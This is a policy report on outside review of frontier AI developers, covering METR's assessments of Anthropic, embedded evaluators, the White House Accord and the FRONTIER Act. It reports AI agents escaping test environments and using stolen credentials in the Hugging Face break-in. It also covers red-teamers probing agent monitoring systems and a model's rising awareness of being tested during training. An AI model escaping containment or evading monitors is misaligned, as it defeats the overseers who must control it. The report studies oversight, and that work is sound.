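She argues that talk of "verifying" developers' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there is no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She would rather have outsiders investigate the important questions directly and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they could decide for themselves what the evidence meant. They could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient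 one, which is nearly impossible if each publishes only a verdict. Other companies could learn which precautions worked, and scientists with less to gain from rapid progress could help set safety standards.

Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited time and must respect some trade secrets. The November redactions show how much the exception for trade secrets can cover, since the most informative evidence about the speed of AI research is probably also among the most valuable to a competitor. A government could see such evidence without the company publishing it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena it from Anthropic. Independent scientists still could not check METR's reasoning, but someone with public authority would know what had been redacted.

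METR's dependence on AI developers gives critics another reason to want the evidence. It takes no money from them but, like the British institute, needs their cooperation, which might make it reluctant to reject a developer's conclusion outright. In all five of its reviews, it accepted that catastrophic risk was low or very low. However, it stated plainly when an argument was inadequate, and in November it questioned Anthropic's judgement about an important threshold, which counts against the suspicion that it is too lenient. The models it reviewed have not caused a catastrophe, which fits a low estimate but does little to confirm it.

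### When the reviewer rejects the argument

METR and Anthropic agree that the risk is low, but METR can believe this without believing that Anthropic has shown it. Policymakers should therefore read METR's assessment of the argument as well as its verdict. Even if the conclusion is correct, a deficient argument should not be reused for a more capable model.

If a sound argument supports a low risk estimate, a policymaker can check whether its premises still hold for the next model. METR's agreement with the low estimate in October depended mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and sixteen days later METR reported that Anthropic was improving those capabilities at about twice the earlier rate. The main premise behind the low estimate was therefore the one most likely to fail soon. A policymaker should treat the October verdict as temporary and press for better evidence about safeguards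 and behaviour while the models' limits still provide some protection.

A review's criticisms can also be more useful than its verdict. In May METR accepted that automated research posed very little risk, but objected that Anthropic had overlooked a large speed-up short of full automation. By November METR had evidence of such a speed-up at Anthropic, where staff said AI was mainly assisting researchers and not yet working independently.

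This affects how a legal duty to obtain outside review should be worded. Anthropic would have passed every time under a rule that required a reviewer to agree the risk was low. If the rule had instead required the developer's own evidence to be adequate, Anthropic would have failed on automated research in February and on misalignment in August.

If nobody yet knows how to rule out misalignment with confidence, no developer of a sufficiently capable model could comply with the stricter rule, and it would amount to a ban on such models until the science improved. Some people would welcome that, while others would think it excessive for a risk that both METR and Anthropic consider low. A less drastic rule could let a developer continue because a model's abilities were limited, but require a new review as soon as they passed a stated level. For that to work, somebody other than the developer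 would have to decide whether the model had passed that level.

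## Evaluators working inside AI companies

Outsiders who review a risk report mostly have to trust the developer's account of the facts. In an embedded evaluation, they work inside the company with nearly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee, so they can check some of those facts themselves. A METR employee first tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. By the end of September, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to host embedded evaluators, and President Trump had endorsed outside checks.

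### From pilot to pledge

The METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The evaluators found and reported weaknesses at both companies. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but its evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

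Meanwhile, models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In July OpenAI revealed the most serious case, the Hugging Face break-in that the UN panel later assessed. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to look for information they needed for a task. Anthropic then disclosed three break-ins by its own models. In August the press reported that a Meta model had reached the internet through a badly configured test environment and compromised another company's systems. OpenAI (2026) added that two outside testing partners had also seen models go beyond the limits of a test. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general later sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face case one of 80 incidents that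 showed a "loss of control".

Outside evaluators who only send prompts to a model cannot tell whether the developer's test environment will contain it or whether anyone will notice if it escapes.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The evaluators spent six days on site instead of the planned two, but could not query the model involved. They had too many records to analyse themselves, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* treats these limits as a reason to arrange access before an incident, when nobody is in a hurry.

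On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers should improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to expand evaluators' access too, describing it as "employee-like access", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

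Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible.

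### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, looking especially for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and unintended hacking.
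2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reads both sets of reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, sets no penalty and puts no government agency in charge of compliance. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it also has no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. There is no rule on who picks the auditor, so each company can choose its own and negotiate what the auditor will see. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the companies will also have a large say in what counts as a good audit.

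The third layer is also weak because an auditor who checks whether controls work "as intended" has to start from the company's intentions. For example, a monitoring system designed to read a tenth of what agents do could pass the audit without reading any more than that.

### Seven decisions to make beforehand

Jacob Charnock and seven co-authors published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* in September, while the companies were still negotiating. The paper discusses seven questions that a developer and an evaluator need to settle: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to come, what terms to agree, what to publish, and where to take serious concerns.

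For the first, they recommend covering at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the restrictions on what they can access, and the models' alignment. They would start assessing alignment during training, because a warning sign may appear midway and be gone from the finished model. For example, while OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent. Someone who tests only the final version would miss a trend like that, or a sudden reversal because the model has stopped writing such thoughts down.

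Evaluators can gather information by testing systems, talking to staff and reading documents. Charnock and colleagues want them to do all three, because each can expose errors in the others. A policy document might state that a monitor covers every agent, a test might show that it misses some, and an engineer might know the reason but never have written it down. The evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company should explain any refusal.

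A fixed visit is easy to plan but may end before the evaluators have followed up an unexpected finding. Its results also go out of date when the company changes its models or monitoring. The paper therefore recommends a continuous presence. Where that is not yet possible, it suggests regular visits, with extra ones after serious incidents. If the company decides each time whether to invite evaluators, it may invite them mainly when it expects a good result. Surprise visits would let evaluators see the company on an ordinary day, but it would be hard to arrange security and staff time at short notice.

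The agreement should also cover access rights, the handling of secrets, conflicts of interest and protection from lawsuits over good-faith testing. The paper recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The evaluators would take serious concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board. Eventually, they should be able to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body, though companies may resist this while participation is voluntary.

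### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Similar arrangements are normal in some other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, as Charnock and colleagues note. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal banking regulator, keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. American slaughterhouses cannot produce meat for people unless a federal inspector is present. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, carries out some inspections without warning.

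These industries also restrict their inspectors. The European Central Bank's teams work in lockable offices and can read a bank's systems but not change them. A country has to consent to each atomic energy inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. So an AI company that vets evaluators or requires them to use its laptops is not necessarily trying to hide something.

Anthropic has used the bank comparison itself, while admitting that it is imperfect. Its main flaw is that bank and nuclear inspectors have legal powers, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement. A bank cannot tell its examiners to leave because it dislikes their findings. The comparison therefore supports the claim that outsiders can work inside a company without exposing its secrets, but not that they can make the company change anything.

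### What the two companies agreed to

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees now had office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic, et l’entreprise ne pourra pas les* describe the terms.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, each with a different job:

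- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether it would notice.
- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. This is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreeing its scope.
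- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks judging how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to find and correct problems during training.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and Mowshowitz describe Apollo's terms in detail.

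| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people; Amodei promised "ongoing access" | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged information or, normally, model architecture | Code, training data and model versions, for the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Right to publish | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
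| Redaction | Only in narrow categories fixed beforehand; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
| What employees say | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo may talk to approved employees, and can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

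The two companies' redaction rules look similar, and both allow large cuts. Neither company may remove a finding just because it is embarrassing, but either may remove commercially sensitive evidence, and the same material is often both. Most of the most informative evidence in METR's November review of Anthropic's research speed had already been removed on these grounds. Evaluators may object publicly to a redaction, which lets readers know that something is missing but not what it was.

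The biggest difference is in the treatment of employees. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only with OpenAI's confirmation or with proof from other sources, such as records it has permission to read. OpenAI has some reason for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a published remark could harm the company unfairly. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation goes any further, which may deter someone who wants to raise a concern about a manager.

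Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks employees help evaluators notice what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

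Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners for valuable work, but concluded that the access was nothing like an employee's. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. The company presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which calls only for an outside assessment of the company's controls, but they fall short of what Altman promised.

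Apollo's assignment is still a substantial advance on earlier testing. It includes finding out whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine the company during internal use, which outsiders have rarely been able to investigate. OpenAI will show Apollo its monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged, but to answer that question Apollo will also have to find out what the systems missed.

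Anthropic's terms are better on nearly every point, but so far only METR has them. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and build a working relationship with the company. Requiring approval is understandable for trade secrets, but it also lets Anthropic block a critical report from a new evaluator more easily than one from an evaluator it knows well.

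### Money and independence

Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but says that pooled or government sources should eventually fund evaluation.

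On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluators to have no owners or governors from frontier AI companies, no other significant business with those companies and no payment that depended on the findings. A company could still pay a fixed fee for an evaluation. Large consulting firms would find the condition about other business harder to meet, because a firm that earns money by helping clients adopt AI has reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make it.

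METR takes no money from AI companies and planned to fund its own work at Anthropic. It says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That is a large sum for a nonprofit evaluator, but Anthropic's minimum share of the Accenture project averages $200 million a year. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

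Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but people in a small field will still have friends and former colleagues at the companies they assess, and some may hope to work there. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with such connections would leave too few experts. They prefer that evaluators declare their connections, rotate between assessments and wait before taking a job with a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. Certain senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they supervised. Anthropic also separates the embedded team from other METR staff who work with the company, and those staff cannot see what the team is doing.

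An evaluator that relies on one customer has even more to lose. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them. Koivula and Tlaie contrast Andersen with TÜV, the German inspection system, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs together founded an association to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865.

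Pooled funding works because no single company can cut off an evaluator's income. An evaluator funded equally by ten companies risks losing at most a tenth of its budget if it angers one of them, whereas an evaluator that gets 80 percent of its budget from one company may not survive a dispute with it. But the ten companies could still agree to prefer lenient evaluators, so someone outside the companies would need to control the fund and choose who gets the work. At present Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, while some legislators want to require audits by law.

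Money also determines how much evaluators can examine. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a workable business model (reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). In Global Security Mag's collection of comments, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and thought the team should grow as the models became more capable. In the same collection, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

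Krell's objection applies much more to favourable findings than to unfavourable ones. A discovery that a monitor does not work is just as valid from six people as from sixty. But if six people find nothing wrong, they may have had time to look at only a small part of the company. Readers therefore need to know what the team examined as well as what it concluded.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents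 think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of* (2026).

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and warning that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

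OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers described in their letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for doing so. In the statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI also repeated its commitment to outside assessors but did not specify the information involved.

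Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The researchers may have broken a legitimate rule, and a company that never enforced its rules could hardly give evaluators access. But the dismissals can discourage other employees even if they were justified, because nobody has explained publicly how far employees may cooperate with an evaluator. OpenAI's list of approved employees makes that limit clearer for those on it, but the safest course for everyone else is to say nothing to an evaluator.

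METR had proposed a partial remedy in October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms. METR asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about restrictions on access. In a private interview, an employee could direct evaluators to the right records without being named as the source, and the evaluators could then publish what they found there.

### Do evaluations mainly help the companies?

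The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that such arrangements mainly help the companies that submit to them. Events in the autumn of 2026 gave this view some support. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators as the first step in a plan to slow AI development. CNA reports that by October AI companies were promoting them as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down. The Trump administration also favoured them, and Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Politicians may see less need for a law if they believe outside evaluators have the danger under control, even though the evaluators have no power to stop anything.

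Evaluation can also shift the burden of proof from the developer to outsiders, who must look for evidence that a model is dangerous while the developer keeps training and using it. If they find none, the company can cite their work as reassurance, though they may have had little time or access. The company also gets expert help in fixing any weakness they do find. Goodfire's findings, for instance, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work. He also mentioned a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined.

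But fixing weaknesses does benefit the public, since a better monitor may prevent the next break-in. Evaluators have also published findings that were awkward for their hosts. Korbak credits METR with revealing the scale of the Hugging Face incident. According to Boise State Public Radio, METR's report on how much faster Anthropic was improving its models alarmed people in the field, and some of them are calling for new regulation. If the arrangement existed only to protect the companies, such findings would have stayed private.

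A second reply is that any future regulator will need people who have practised inspecting AI companies. The pilots have begun to train such people and have shown which contract terms cause trouble. But the strength of this reply depends on how likely regulation is, and a voluntary scheme that appears to work could make regulation less likely.

The critics' case is strongest against evaluation as a substitute for rules, and much weaker against evaluation as a source of evidence. Companies could answer part of the criticism without waiting for a law by announcing beforehand how they would respond to a bad result. For example, OpenAI could promise to stop letting its newest model work unsupervised if METR found that the company's monitors missed more than a stated share of test attacks, and not to resume until METR had tested the repairs. Outsiders could then see whether OpenAI had kept its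 promise.

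## The FRONTIER Act and other plans to choose the judges by law

Anthropic and OpenAI picked their own embedded evaluators and negotiated what those evaluators could see. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would limit that freedom by requiring the largest developers to hire a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to their records, systems and staff. Developers could still choose which licensed assessor to hire.

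Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that it began as part of their draft Great American AI Act, a 269-page package they released in June and later split up. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee. It was still in committee in early December, and Trahan was rewriting it.

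### Three tiers of developer

The bill applies to anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's reporting rule. It groups developers into tiers by size, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Totals over the past 36 months, including affiliates | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No financial threshold | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
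| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; register with Commerce; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

A developer has to meet both financial tests, for revenue and for AI spending, to be in the top tier. A developer with $7 billion of revenue and $12 billion of AI spending is in it, but one with $2 billion of revenue and $15 billion of AI spending is not. The second developer still counts as large, so it needs the yearly audit but not a licensed verifier.

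Because the figures are three-year totals, a fast-growing company can reach the top tier quickly. Revenues of $0.4 billion, $1.2 billion and $3.6 billion in successive years add up to $5.2 billion. But a well-funded start-up could train a very capable model, use it heavily in its own research and stay out of the top tier because it sold very little. Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so only Congress could bring that start-up into the top tier.

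### Two audits, two questions

The yearly auditor checks whether a large developer has substantially followed its own risk framework, which sets out thresholds and safeguards. Such an audit might have caught the failure at Anthropic, where bioweapon filters were off for eleven months. But a developer that followed a weak framework would pass. Commerce would have to limit this problem by setting minimum requirements for frameworks.

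A licensed verifier, which the bill calls an "independent verification organization", has the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, both for the models the developer sells and for those it only uses internally. They are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

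Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring benefits worth $20 billion and sees a 1 percent chance that it will do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the verifier puts the chance at 3 percent, the expected damage is $30 billion and the model fails. Superforecasters and AI experts have differed by far more than a factor of three on the chance of the worst outcomes, so the result could depend on who makes the estimate.

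The verifier would also decide how much risk is acceptable. The benefits may go mainly to the developer and its customers, while the harm could fall on people who never used the model. The British MPs who proposed a new regulator in November wanted ministers to set the limits on risk. The American bill leaves much of this judgement to private organisations, though the Commerce Department would have to approve their methods.

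The bill's definition of "catastrophic risk" also covers smaller disasters than the term usually does. It includes the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve a model helping someone make or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

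### What happens to a bad report

The verifier would send its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is enough. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion. A finding like METR's October verdict on Anthropic may need such a revision.

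The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets, among other things, but Commerce can read the original and decide whether a redaction goes too far. No official had that power over Anthropic's redactions of METR's November review.

The bill does much less to make developers fix the problems. A developer must describe the corrective action it "has taken or intends to take", but no clause plainly requires it to follow the verifier's advice. Commerce must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might create such a requirement, though that phrase appears in a passage about overseeing verifiers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

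Fines for breaking the verification rules go up to $1 million per violation per day. That would be a serious expense for a company that barely qualifies for the top tier, since revenue of $5 billion over three years averages about $4.6 million a day. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might regard the fine as a minor expense.

### How Commerce would choose the verifiers

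The Secretary of Commerce would appoint a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would issue the licences. Applicants would have to explain how they planned to test safeguards, how their methods would keep up with the technology and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could license only applicants that were independent of the AI industry and had adequate plans.

Verifiers could lose their licences if they became too close to the industry, departed seriously from their plans, used methods that technology had made obsolete, or verified models that turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, a verifier would be protected if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. These rules give verifiers a reason to be strict with the companies that pay them, but may also tempt them to protect themselves by listing many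 unlikely problems.

Losing the licence would be the main penalty, because the bill shields licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity might persuade cautious firms to enter a risky business, but it removes most of the threat of damages, which gives auditors in other fields a reason to be careful.

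The bill's conflict-of-interest rules vary in strictness. A yearly auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Commerce would write the rules for verifiers, which must cover their funding, revenue, staff and leaders. The bill does not state whether a verifier could also sell consulting services to a developer or help other clients adopt the developer's products, so Commerce would need to decide.

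The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for verifiers. It would count them, assess whether they could meet demand, look for barriers to new entrants and check how independent they are from the industry. The reports would let Congress see whether a few firms dominated the work, but Congress would have to act on the findings itself.

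### Power to stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that discovered such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, but would have no power to stop the model.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could also ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would require written findings, last 90 days and be renewable only on new findings. Courts could review it, and Commerce would have to publish it with any necessary redactions.

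These rules would supply much of what was missing when Commerce used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under these rules. But they might still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as foreign spying.

The June restrictions lasted 19 days. A provisional order of that length could end before any court could review it, except on constitutional grounds. Congress would get a copy within three days, and Commerce would have to publish its reasons if it lifted the order early. These requirements would clearly improve openness, but a mistaken order could still keep a model off the market for weeks.

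### The states got there first

California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish risk frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also requires yearly third-party audits, and in June 2026 it was the only one of the three laws to require any, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names all three as the kind of law the federal bill is meant to displace.

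As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting when these relate to catastrophic risk. States could still pass laws to protect children, regulate companies that use AI and set terms for their own purchases. The June draft was broader. After the sponsors narrowed it, the advocacy group Public Knowledge decided to support the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

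ARI, an advocacy group, objected that the market for verifiers would take years to set up, while the ban on state rules would begin at once and never expire. The bill's deadlines support this complaint. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, Commerce would have until late August to write the licensing rules. If it then licensed the first verifier at the end of December, very large developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029. If no qualified verifier applied, the duty to hire one would never begin. The yearly audits would start sooner, but developers would still have a year to arrange the first.

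The industry argues for a single national law because companies cannot easily follow many different ones. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress had not (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Both have a point, but the bill could meet Schruers's concern without leaving a gap in oversight if state audit laws stayed in force until licensed verifiers had begun work.

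Trahan has moved towards the states' side. On 19 November she released an outline under which states could keep laws stricter than the federal one, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law was stricter. A state law might, for example, require more frequent audits than the federal one but give auditors less access.

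The revision would also add audit and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December.

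The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but it will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Frank Pallone is in line to lead the Energy and Commerce Committee, as Keith (2026) notes in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*. Trump would still have to sign any law unless Congress overrode his veto. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

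### Rival plans

Other proposals would have the government do more of the judging. Senator Mark Warner wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead the testing and verification of models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer has proposed that the same agency set standards for using AI agents securely. A Senate bill would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. Opponents blocked the bill on 29 September, the day Trump and the companies signed the voluntary White House Accord.

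Government testers would not depend on developers for fees, but they would need far more money and staff than the American testing centre has had. A check 45 days before release would come too late to catch dangers from developers' internal use of a model, which the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would cover.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. Lieu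 is also drafting a separate bill on testing and audits.

Anthropic circulated its own draft in Congress, and Politico published it in October. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Without licensing, evaluators such as METR could start work immediately, but the government would have no licence to revoke if an evaluator was careless or compliant. Requiring a court's agreement first would protect developers from arbitrary orders but would delay action in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act's temporary suspension followed by review is better suited to a danger that might be imminent.

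A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would have Congress itself decide what risk is acceptable. It would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Assessors would still have to determine which systems met the legal definition, but they would not weigh a banned system's benefits against its risks.

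The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more flexible. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, the law's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. They may go without outsiders if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is realistic while experts are scarce, but it lets developers benefit from the shortage. Someone other than the developer therefore needs to check how hard it searched.

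### What an audit could certify

At the December debate Schruers argued that lawmakers should first define what an AI audit would measure, and against what standard. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for outside audits, offers part of an answer. It describes four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies:

- **Level 1:** auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and have to take much of the company's information on trust.
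- **Level 2:** auditors get deeper access and look at practices across the company, so they rely less on its unverified statements.
- **Level 3:** auditors gain still more access and check more of the evidence for themselves.
- **Level 4:** auditors verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

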